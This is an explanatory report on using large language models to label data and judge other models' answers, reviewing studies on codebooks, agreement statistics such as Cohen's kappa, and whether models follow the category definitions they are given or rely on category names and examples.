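# Language models as labellers and judges: when a model's reading of an instruction can replace a human's

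## What does it mean for a model to label in a person's place?

Annotation, or labelling, means assigning a category or score to each item in a collection. A political scientist may need ten thousand news articles sorted by topic, and a software company may want every answer from its chatbot marked as good or bad. Until a few years ago, people did most of this work, as research assistants, experts, or crowd workers who take small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Computer programs could help, but they needed word lists or examples that people had already labelled. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, can label items without either. A person writes an instruction in ordinary language and attaches an item, and the model returns a label.

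Researchers use models in this way to annotate data. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT tweets one at a time, each with a written definition of content moderation (the screening of what users post on social media). ChatGPT then marked the tweet as relevant or irrelevant to that subject.

Developers use models as judges to grade or compare the output of other models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a user's question with answers from two chatbots, and GPT-4 picked the better answer or called a tie. The instruction for a judge often contains a rubric, a written set of criteria for a good answer. Their rubric listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without defining any of them.

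Developers can also use these judgments to train models. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that explains medicines in plain words. The chatbot drafts two explanations, a judge picks the plainer one, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write drafts like it. *FairJudge* (2026) calls this use "preference-based alignment" and lists it with evaluation as a task for which model judges have become practical. When judgments are used for training, an error in them also affects how the next model behaves.

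In each use, the model does a job that a hired person could do, and it has the same difficulty. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to test search engines, classes both model judges and crowd workers as third-party assessors, meaning that they grade a search result without having had the need that prompted the search. They must work out what somebody else wanted, usually from a few words.

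### From an intended meaning to a label

A researcher turns what she wants to know into a written instruction, often a codebook, which is a set of category definitions and rules. The annotator, who may be a person or a model, then labels the data by applying a rule, which this report calls the annotator's reading of the instruction. Mismatches can arise between what the researcher wants to know and the instruction, between the instruction and the reading, and between the reading and the label.

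An instruction may fail to express the intended meaning. For example, Gilardi and colleagues describe one task in their methods as deciding whether a tweet is in favour of, against or neutral about *repealing* Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In the codebook, the task is to decide whether the tweet takes a positive, negative or neutral stance towards Section 230 itself. A tweet that demands repeal is therefore "in favour" under the first wording and "negative" under the second. The loose description did no harm because ChatGPT and the human annotators all worked from the codebook. But a researcher who pasted the description into a prompt and interpreted the labels by the codebook would have mistaken supporters of the law for opponents, and vice versa.

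The annotator may also apply a rule that differs from the written one. Under the same codebook, a tweet that Twitter has marked as "disputed" is irrelevant to content moderation, because it is an example of moderated content and does not discuss moderation. An annotator who skims the definition could easily mark it relevant. ChatGPT seems to have made a similar mistake with tweets from January 2023, often misclassifying those about the suspension of particular users. Gilardi and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of examples in the prompt, which would mean the instruction was at fault. But they scored ChatGPT only on texts where two research assistants, working from the same codebook, had agreed, so the written definition was enough for those readers. The wrong labels alone are not enough to tell whether the fault lay in the instruction or in ChatGPT's reading of it.

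Finally, the label can vary even when the instruction and the item stay the same. People get tired and click the wrong box, and models have a temperature setting that controls how random their output is. When Gilardi and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same texts twice at each temperature, the two labels matched 91% of the time on average at the default of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.2.

The remedy for a mismatch depends on where it arose. Running the model five times and taking the majority label will remove many random slips, but it won't help if the model consistently misreads a definition. If the instruction itself specifies the wrong thing, improving the model won't help either.

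### One word, two definitions of protest

Social scientists had a vocabulary for these problems long before language models. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separate four levels in any measurement. The first is the background concept, the range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy". The second is the systematized concept, the specific formulation a researcher chooses from that range, usually with an explicit definition. The third is the indicators, the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores they produce. In text annotation, the codebook serves as the indicator and the labels are the scores. The annotator's reading is part of applying the codebook, so it has no separate level in this scheme.

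The word "protest" shows why the choice of definition cannot be left to the annotator. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, written for a dataset of political gatherings in the United States, cover events that voice a grievance against a political target and also events "expressing support" of one. A campaign rally counts if it is free and open to the public. A lone person with a sign also counts, because there is no minimum crowd size. The project uses "protest" as shorthand for all these events and acknowledges that its scope is broader than the word.

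CAMEO, a scheme for sorting reported political events into numbered categories, defines protest differently from the Crowd Counting Consortium. Its protest category, as reproduced in Parus Analytics' *14: Protest*, covers actions *against* a target, and its usage notes place any civilian action in support of the target in category 05. CAMEO also counts strikes as protest, whereas the Consortium stopped recording them in April 2023.

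Suppose a researcher gives a model a news report of a free public rally for a senator and asks only whether it describes a protest. If the model answers no, the label is wrong for the consortium's dataset and right for a CAMEO dataset. The question has a correct answer only once somebody has fixed the systematized concept, so neither the article nor a better grasp of English can settle it. People can still argue that a definition is poor, for example because a study of dissent should leave out campaign rallies. Adcock and Collier treat that as a dispute about concepts, separate from whether the labels capture the adopted definition.

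Halterman and Keith (2024) use the same contrast in *Codebook LLMs* and describe two ways a model can end up measuring the background concept. The researcher may supply only a category name or a one-line description, so the model can rely only on the associations it learned in training. Or she may supply the full codebook, and the model may still label from those associations. Halterman and Keith, among others, have found experimental evidence of this second failure.

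### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the labels measure the construct, the property the researcher intends to measure. Labels can have one without the other. A rule that marks an article as a protest report whenever it contains the word "protest" will give identical results every time, but it will also mark an article about a chief executive who protests his innocence. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, see a tension between reliability and validity, because mechanical rules are easy to reproduce but tend to miss the concept, while rules that leave more to judgment stay closer to it but make disagreement more likely.

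The distinction applies to grading as much as to research data. Thomas and colleagues recall the early years of the Web Track at TREC, a series of shared tests for search engines. Several teams tried using the links between web pages and concluded that links did not help and probably made results worse. Links are extremely useful for web search. The teams worked carefully but reached the wrong conclusion because the tests used tasks and relevance criteria that did not resemble what people did on the web.

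Reliability is the easier of the two to put a number on. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, but this can flatter them when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

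Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments as acceptable or not. Each marks 90 as acceptable, and they agree on 90 comments. By chance alone, both would choose "acceptable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "not acceptable" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is this low because the annotators often disagree about which comments to reject. They both accept 85 comments and both reject 5, but each rejects another 5 that the other accepts, so they share only half of their rejections. If the study is about the rejected comments, 90% agreement is very misleading. If each annotator had split the comments evenly between the labels, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

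Kappa in this form compares two annotators who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, such as scores of 1 and 5 on a five-point scale compared with scores of 4 and 5. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within items to the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 100 comments above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

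Both statistics concern agreement between annotators, but it is harder to say what such agreement can prove about validity. In the experiment by Gilardi and colleagues, ChatGPT at low temperature agreed with itself 97% of the time across the tasks, but when it labelled the January 2023 tweets for relevance, it matched the research assistants on only 59% of them.

### How the practice spread

Two papers from the first half of 2023 did much to make the case for using models in these roles.

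Gilardi and colleagues had the codebooks from an earlier study of content moderation, along with the tweets and news articles that research assistants had labelled for it. They added tweets from January 2023, in case ChatGPT had memorised older material, for a total of 6,183 texts. They gave the same instructions to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, with no worked examples) and to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, screened for location and past performance. The tasks ranged from a yes-or-no decision on relevance to a choice among fourteen ways of framing a policy issue.

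ChatGPT's accuracy, measured as agreement with the research assistants, was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time and two research assistants did so 79% of the time, compared with the 91% and 97% for pairs of ChatGPT runs. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about one thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. For a researcher with a million tweets to label, the low price was probably as good a reason to use ChatGPT as its accuracy.

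The comparison is limited because the accuracy figure leaves out every text on which the two research assistants disagreed. These texts made up about a fifth of the material on average, and were presumably the hardest to label. Agreement between two crowd workers also differs from agreement between two runs of ChatGPT, because the workers read each text separately, while the runs come from one model and can share a misreading.

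Zheng and colleagues compared a model with people at grading, as Gilardi's team had for annotation. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare each pair twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times; otherwise they recorded a tie. They did this because GPT-4's verdict often depended on which answer came first. In a separate trial with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

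The paper's best-known finding is that GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, which removes roughly a third of the votes. The table shows the results with ties included.

| Agreement on MT-bench | GPT-4 and humans | Humans and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Opening question, ties included | 66% | 63% |
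| Follow-up question, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up question, ties included | 66% | 67% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Correcting for those baselines, as kappa does, turns GPT-4's 85% into 0.70 and its 66% into 0.49. Agreement was nearly 100% when one chatbot was much stronger than the other, but fell to about 70% when they were well matched, which is when a developer choosing between two versions of a product most needs help. Still, human voters agreed with one another no more often on the same questions, which is the relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to pay for human votes.

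The models in both papers are now several generations old, and later ones have done better against a stricter human standard. Nakamura and colleagues took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies and had 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students (the authors themselves) label the same texts using the same codebooks. Every model except one older, weaker one agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often. The design may have favoured the models, because the researchers drafted most of the codebooks from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5. They repeated the analysis for three studies with the original, more detailed codebooks and report that the main findings held.

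## Does the model apply the definition it is given?

Suppose a codebook contains a category called RALLY, with a definition and a worked example, and a model correctly gives that label to a news report. The model may have applied the definition, matched the category's name to the word "rally" in the report, or matched the report to the example. All three methods produce the same label, so we cannot tell from a high accuracy score which one the model used.

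Whether a model uses the definition or just the category name matters when a researcher's definition departs from ordinary usage, as with a definition of protest that counts rallies in support of a senator. A model that labels by category name will do well on the conventional cases but miss the unconventional ones, which will barely lower its score if the sample contains few of them. Researchers have to set up the task so that the definition, the name and the examples imply different labels to find out which one the model relies on.

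### Early doubts

Before ChatGPT was released, Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models a few training examples of a reasoning task with an instruction that was sensible, irrelevant or misleading. The models learned as fast with many of the irrelevant and misleading instructions as with the sensible ones.

In the same year, Min and colleagues put random labels on the worked examples in a prompt in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Accuracy often fell very little, which suggested that models learned the task's format and possible labels from the examples, and relied less on which text went with which label. However, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that models can also learn new pairings of texts and labels from examples, and can lose accuracy when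 the pairings are wrong.

### Tests for a codebook

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests that a researcher can run on her own codebook. Four of them need no human labels, so she can run them before paying anybody to read a text. The first checks that the model returns only labels that exist in the codebook. In the second, she gives the model a definition copied word for word from the codebook and asks for its label, and in the third she does the same with an example. The model can answer both by matching the text. In the fourth, she reverses or shuffles the order of the categories and counts how many labels change. Ideally none do, because the definitions stay the same.

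The other three tests compare the model's answers with reference labels. In the first, Halterman and Keith add an arbitrary exception to the codebook, under which a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also add a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should withdraw the label only when both the exception and the elephant are present. To pass, it must answer correctly for all four combinations of original or altered codebook with original or altered document. The second test replaces the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. The third shuffles the names so that each is paired with another category's definition.

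Halterman and Keith tried these tests on the BFRS codebook, which sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. They used four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Three of the four did well on the first three tests, so they could find the right passage of the codebook when given its exact words. All four changed some labels when the categories were listed in a different order. Halterman and Keith ran the remaining tests on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Both did badly on the elephant test, and both lost accuracy when the category names were replaced with neutral ones or were moved to other definitions.

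The order test can catch a problem that accuracy scores don't reveal. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters sort political events into 15 categories with a detailed codebook. The task requires careful reading, since an activist's announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as a concession. Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the models' labels on average, yet accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%.

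Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers. The model put a party manifesto's sentence in favour of education funding in the welfare category and offered an education category as an alternative, although the welfare entry excludes education. It labelled a protest report whose first sentence contained the word "rally" as a rally, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. These errors suggest that the model relied on category names and familiar words. But a codebook can cause errors too. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) found unclear or conflicting rules in the BFRS codebook.

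### Giving each definition another category's name

Halterman and Keith's last test measures how often a model follows the definitions after the names have been moved to different definitions. A low score could mean that the model stuck to the names or that it became confused. Mishra and colleagues designed an audit that distinguishes the two.

They start with a codebook that pairs names ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … with definitions d₁, d₂, …, and move every definition to a different name. Definition dⱼ goes to the name with index π(j), where π is a shuffle such that π(j) ≠ j for every j. Each definition keeps its wording, clarifications and examples.

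Suppose the definition of a march now appears under the name RALLY, and the model receives a report that human coders labelled as a march. The model should answer RALLY if it applies the definitions, but it will answer MARCH if it goes by the names. Mishra and colleagues count the first answer as following the definition and the second as keeping the original label. They record any other category as "other" and anything outside the list as invalid. They repeated this test with ten shuffles of each codebook, on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared. The table gives the average results for Mistral-7B and how often a random choice among the categories would match the definition.

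| Dataset | Categories | Followed the definition | Random choice | Kept the original label | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 11% | 13% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 8% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 2% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

On the protest data, Mistral-7B kept the original label in 55.8% of cases and followed the definition in 10.8%. The 10.8% is slightly below chance, so there is no sign that the model adopted the new pairing of names and definitions.

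It would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the definitions, though. With the proper codebook, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 0.545 on the Pakistani reports. F1 combines precision P (of the times the model used a label, the share that were right) with recall R (of the cases that deserved the label, the share the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Mishra and colleagues average F1 over the categories, giving larger ones more weight. F1 is not the same as the share of matching labels, but the two are close enough to show that the model's answers changed. After the shuffle, only 21% of its answers matched the original labels. If the model had ignored the definitions, shuffling them would have made no difference. The definitions therefore affected its answers but did not determine them, since about two thirds were categories that neither the definition nor the original label supported.

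The audit may be unfair to models, because a person told that "march" now means a stationary gathering might also slip, or suspect a typing error and carry on as before. A similar swap by He and colleagues has no human score to compare with, because, as they acknowledge, they did not put human coders through the same changes. Mishra and colleagues present their shuffled codebooks as a diagnostic, not as categories anyone would use. The audit also tests only one way a codebook can surprise an annotator, by pairing familiar definitions with the wrong names. Real codebooks more often keep the familiar name and change which cases it covers.

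### Fine-tuning and worked examples

A researcher whose model scores badly can fine-tune it by training it further on texts that people have labelled. Halterman and Keith did this for the Pakistani reports and raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.53 to 0.82. An improvement this large seems to show that the model has learned to apply the codebook.

Mishra and colleagues repeated their audit before and after fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets, using the same ten shuffles each time. Scores under the proper codebook rose for all six combinations of model and dataset. Under the shuffled codebooks, agreement with the original labels also rose in all six, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. The largest rise was for Mistral-7B on the Pakistani reports, where the share of answers that followed the definition did not measurably change. On the protest data, both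 models followed the definitions less often after fine-tuning. Only Llama on the manifestos followed them more often, by 2 points, while its agreement with the original labels rose by nearly 5.

The likely reason is that the training texts always came with their old labels. A model can do well on them by learning which texts get which label, without using the definition. This may be acceptable for a researcher who will never change the codebook. But if she fine-tunes a model and later revises a definition, she could easily keep getting labels that follow the old one, and she would see no sign of this in the output.

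Worked examples raise the same problem. In one common method, a program finds the labelled training texts most similar to the new text and puts them in the prompt with their labels. With 20 such examples, Mistral-7B's F1 score on held-out Pakistani reports rose from 0.548 to 0.774. Mishra and colleagues then left out the language model and gave each report the most common label among its retrieved examples. This vote achieved 93% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the retrieved labels, and better use of the codebook can account for only a little of it.

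Examples can also help a model accept an unusual definition. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues again moved every definition to a different name and included retrieved examples in the prompt. When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B's average F1 score against the new pairing was between 0.021 and 0.025, depending on the dataset. With the same texts and definitions but example labels that matched the new pairing, it was between 0.485 and 0.704. So Mistral-7B could follow the new pairing when the example labels matched it.

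Definitions did much less to correct misleading examples. Mishra and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B by putting conflicting labels on the examples and then adding the original codebook to the prompt. Adding the codebook raised the F1 score against the original labels in five of six comparisons, by at most 0.048, and lowered it in the sixth.

These results seem to conflict with those of Min and colleagues, who found that random labels on examples often did little harm. The examples may explain the difference. Random labels give the model no pattern to follow, whereas Mishra and colleagues changed the labels consistently and used the examples most similar to the text being labelled. A researcher who revises a definition should therefore relabel her examples too.

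### When the definition is narrower or broader than the model's own

Toxicity is a good test of whether a model applies a definition that shifts the boundary of a familiar word, because the word is common and datasets define it differently. One dataset may count only attacks on people for their race or religion, while another may count any disruptive behaviour in an online game. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied how nine models label comments under such definitions.

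The researchers first measured definition-specific familiarity, which is how close each model's own idea of toxicity was to each dataset's definition. They asked the model a question such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and passed its answer and the dataset's official definition to an encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The familiarity score is the similarity of the two lists, averaged over six encoders. The calculation needs no labelled data, so a researcher could use it to compare models before starting work.

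Across 54 pairs of a model and a dataset, familiarity had a partial correlation of 0.41 with accuracy when the prompt contained only the name of the task (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Casanova and colleagues removed the average differences between datasets, because some are harder than others. Within a dataset, models whose explanation was closer to the official definition therefore tended to label more accurately. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts themselves had no such positive relationship with accuracy.

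A correlation of 0.41 means that familiarity accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, so it predicts accuracy only roughly. The correlation may also partly reflect general ability, since a stronger model could be better at both explaining toxicity and spotting it. The calculation removes differences between datasets but not between models. Casanova and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational.

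Researchers tested whether better prompts could correct a model's mistakes. They took the comments that a model had labelled wrongly when given only the task's name, and tried again with the official definition, four worked examples, both, and prompts that a program had optimised. These additions corrected 34.8% of the errors, but only 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence. The official definition alone raised average accuracy across the nine models from 80.3% to 82.0%.

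The 34.8% is only the share of wrong answers that the models changed, because in a yes-or-no task any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Calculating it also means treating the dataset's labels as correct. Some of the remaining "errors" may be comments on which the model was right, or on which reasonable people would disagree, and we shouldn't expect any prompt to correct those.

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong dataset. As one would expect, narrow definitions, which required an attack on somebody's identity, led the models to flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions led them to flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. On comments from the Fox News website, average accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a definition of toxicity in gaming to 78.4% with a definition of hate speech on Twitter. So the choice of definition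 made a large difference, even though the right definition corrected only a minority of errors.

Mistral-Small-24B, the model whose errors were easiest to correct, changed 73.7% of its wrong answers to right ones under the Twitter definition, but it also changed 21.0% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it had been right about 78% of the time, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

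A researcher who pasted in the wrong definition could not have detected the mistake from the models' confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, that confidence averaged 87.0 without a definition, 88.1 with the right one, and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones. A model can be quite confident that a comment is not hate speech under a narrow definition, without any information that the researcher meant to supply a broader one. Casanova and colleagues make a similar point, that the confidence applies to the answer given the instruction and not to whether the instruction is the right one.

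### Do the findings conflict?

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed evidence on whether models follow definitions, based on tests of GPT-4 and three smaller models on four tasks. In discussing an experiment that swapped definitions between labels, the paper says that models generally gave priority to the explicit definition. But it concludes overall that models often fall back on what they learned in training, particularly in general language tasks.

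The swap experiment is hard to use as evidence for either view. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the proper definitions and 0.74 on average with the swapped ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 mostly followed the swapped definitions if the answer key was changed to match them, but mostly ignored them if the key kept the original labels. The paper's formula for the score fits either key.

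In one worked example from Mohammadi and colleagues, LLaMA-3 chose whichever label carried the definition of "neutral" in all six possible arrangements of the definitions. Adding expert definitions to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on sorting posts about mental health from 0.41 to 0.46, but lowered its score on the sentence task from 0.86 to 0.80. Definitions may help more with specialised categories, which a model understands less well to begin with, although they lowered LLaMA-3's score on the mental-health posts from 0.29 to 0.16. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 plainly false definitions for the sentence task, it declined to label. If a researcher has made a mistake in the codebook, a refusal is more useful than labels that follow the mistake or silently revert to the usual meaning.

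Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from differences in what the experimenters changed. He and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tried two changes on the same models and events. When they replaced the category names with neutral placeholders, prompts with definitions reached F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.63, while a prompt with worked examples but no definitions reached only 0.15. The models evidently got a lot from the definitions when the names were uninformative. When they instead paired the real names with other definitions, the scores for the prompts with definitions fell to between 0.08 and 0.19.

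The second result probably exaggerates the influence of the names, because the prompts with moved names still used some of the original names in the instruction and the examples of how to answer, which gave the models contradictory guidance. A cleaner design uses invented words as labels throughout. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) calls its four categories "tomil", "varek", "selmo" and "drava", so a model without the definitions should do no better than chance (25%).

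The experiments suggest that a category's name strongly shapes a model's initial interpretation of what the researcher wants, which the definition then adjusts. That would explain why models can use definitions under neutral names, why they flag fewer comments under a narrower definition of toxicity, and why they have trouble applying a definition that directly contradicts the category's name. This is a conjecture, since the experiments used different models and tasks and recorded only the labels.

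The evidence that larger models follow definitions more closely is weak. Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller version of their audit on four models, with one shuffle and 200 documents from each dataset. On the protest data, Llama-3.3-70B followed the definition in 24.5% of cases, more than Mistral-7B (16.5%) but less than Llama-3-8B (28.0%), a model about a ninth of its size. Llama-3.3-70B did best on the Pakistani reports, also with 24.5%, but never followed the definition on the manifestos. Casanova and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how many of its errors better prompts could correct.

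Almost all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Newer frontier models may well be better at following an unusual definition. High agreement with human labels, such as Nakamura and colleagues found for more recent models, doesn't show that a model follows the definition it is given, because a model that relies on category names can also agree with people when the definitions are conventional. A researcher can test her own model by reversing the order of the categories, which requires no human labels, or by replacing their names with invented words, which requires only the labels she would already need to measure accuracy.

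### The form of the question

The experiments so far changed the codebook. A model's reading may also change with the form of the question, even if the text it interprets stays the same. This has become a practical issue in American law, where judges often give weight to the "ordinary meaning" of a word in a statute or contract. The federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline.

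*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such answers are. The researchers took 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which about 30 people had judged each one. In one dispute, a driver has cover for car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his GPS device. The researchers asked 15 models in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. They asked for "yes or no" and for "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered multiple-choice answers in two orders. They then translated every answer into "covered" or "not covered", so a consistent model would give the same judgment all nine times.

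That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. This figure understates the consistency a sensible user would find, since the 15 models include GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and several that were not trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 did considerably better, giving the same judgment in at least eight of the nine formats for 68 of the 138 disputes, although it did so in all nine for only five.

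Some of the formats are also hard to parse. Many people would hesitate over "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance?", and models are known to have difficulty with negation. Four formats, three of which asked for disagreement or contained a negated statement, produced about two thirds of the answers that departed from a model's usual judgment. But when Purushothama and colleagues left those four out, the models were still unanimous only about a third of the time, so the confusing questions leave much of the instability unexplained.

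With the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answers correlated fairly closely with people's. Purushothama and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" to predict what most people had said, and were right for 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". They did not test any reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and might be steadier. For the models they did test, they warn of "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want.

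## What does agreement with human labels prove?

Most researchers who label data with a model check it by having people label a sample and comparing the model's labels with theirs. They report F1 or kappa, and if the score is high enough, they use the model for the rest. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that a high score shows that the model is a reliable annotator but not that its labels are valid. The model may have relied on a correlate of the construct, a feature of the text that usually accompanies it but isn't part of it.

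Suppose a researcher uses a model to label whether tweets support or oppose a law. If 90% of the tweets are either angry and opposed or cheerful and supportive, a model that detects only mood will agree with careful human annotators 90% of the time. But it will label a supporter who is furious about a plan to repeal the law as an opponent. If supporters grow angrier during a repeal campaign, the researcher will wrongly record a fall in support.

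Pita's clearest example of a shortcut comes from 2019, when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary sentence pairs, answering yes whenever the two share most of their words is usually right, so the researchers wrote pairs where that answer is wrong. In a pair of this kind, "The lawyer beside the judge slept" contains every word of "The judge slept" but doesn't imply it. The models scored below 10%, while guessing would have given 50% and people reached 97%. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and the task is simpler than labelling a social-science construct. Pita therefore uses the result to show that models can rely on such shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often they do.

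### People and ChatGPT on the same speed dates

Researchers need evidence that does not come from anybody's labels to tell whether a model and human labellers agree because they read the text correctly or because they share a shortcut. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) knew which pairs of students had exchanged contact details after 964 four-minute speed dates, as 23% did. ChatGPT (GPT-4) read each transcript and rated, from 1 to 9, how likely the two were to say yes to each other. Four people rated 500 of the transcripts, and eighteen others watched the dates on video.

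| Who rated the dates | Consistency of the ratings | Correlation with exchanging details |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from transcripts | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| People, from transcripts | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| People, from video | 0.92 | 0.31 |

ChatGPT was much more consistent than the people who read the same transcripts, but it was no better at predicting the outcome. Consistency here is the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely several ratings of the same date match, averaged over all the questions. The ratings compared came from three runs of the model for ChatGPT and from different raters for people.

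ChatGPT's ratings also correlated with those of the human raters who read the transcripts, at 0.21 to 0.35, so ChatGPT and the raters agreed with each other more than either matched what happened. Pita attributes this to a shared folk theory of attraction, but acknowledges that this is one study and that it concerns prediction, not labelling.

The gap between those correlations doesn't prove a shared mistake. Two raters who used all the relevant information in a transcript would agree perfectly but could still predict matches poorly, because the transcript leaves out looks and tone of voice. The yes-or-no outcome also limits the correlation. When 23% of pairs match, normally distributed ratings would correlate with the outcome at only about 0.72, even if every matching pair were rated above every non-matching pair.

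The words that went with high ratings are better evidence of shared mistakes. Matz and colleagues counted words in 117 categories and compared each count with the ratings and with whether the daters exchanged details. A positive tone correlated at 0.28 with ChatGPT's ratings and 0.19 with people's, but only 0.05 with exchanging details. Talk about money was among the strongest signs that a date would fail, and neither ChatGPT nor the human raters used it. Pita's own example of a shared mistake is weaker because people barely made it (−0.06). ChatGPT treated words such as "not" and "never" as a bad sign (−0.29), although they went slightly with success (0.09).

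The human readers' ratings correlated at 0.33 on average with the daters' own ratings of the date, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 for ChatGPT's, so the readers were not simply applying a stereotype either. An annotator can evidently be fairly good at judging how a date felt and poor at judging whether it led anywhere, even though the two are closely related. From the readers' and ChatGPT's ratings alone, the researchers could not have told which of these the raters were measuring.

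### Rewording the question

Pita also argues that the prompt is part of the measuring instrument, so changing its wording can change what the model measures. The evidence is about moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgments draw on several separate concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

According to the figures Pita collects, Rathje and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each concern, and it found only about 15 of every 100 comments that people had labelled as authority. When Bulla and colleagues (2025) showed it all the concerns at once and asked which applied, it used the authority label far too often. Human annotators had given that label to only 13 to 19 of every 100 comments that the model labelled as authority. The two studies may differ in more than the wording of the question. Pita also reports a cleaner comparison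 from Abdurahman and colleagues (2024), who kept the comments the same. Without worked examples, the model used the authority label 96% more often than people did, and with examples it used the label 38% less often than they did.

Pita concludes that an instrument whose errors change direction in this way is not measuring authority, which is slightly too strong. A model could rank the comments sensibly from least to most concerned with authority and only become stricter or more lenient when the prompt changes. But changes in strictness are unlikely to be the whole problem, because the best model in Bulla's study reached an F1 score of only 0.25 on authority, compared with 0.67 for the best human annotator. Labels for care stayed stable under the same kinds of change.

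### Care as three questions

Pita's remedy, grain calibration, starts from the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1995 requirement that evidence of validity should include evidence that the process behind a score is the one the theory describes. With a typical prompt, a researcher cannot see that process. Pita would have her list the construct's components, have the model report which words support its answer on each, and state how the answers combine into a label. A typical prompt may omit any of these steps.

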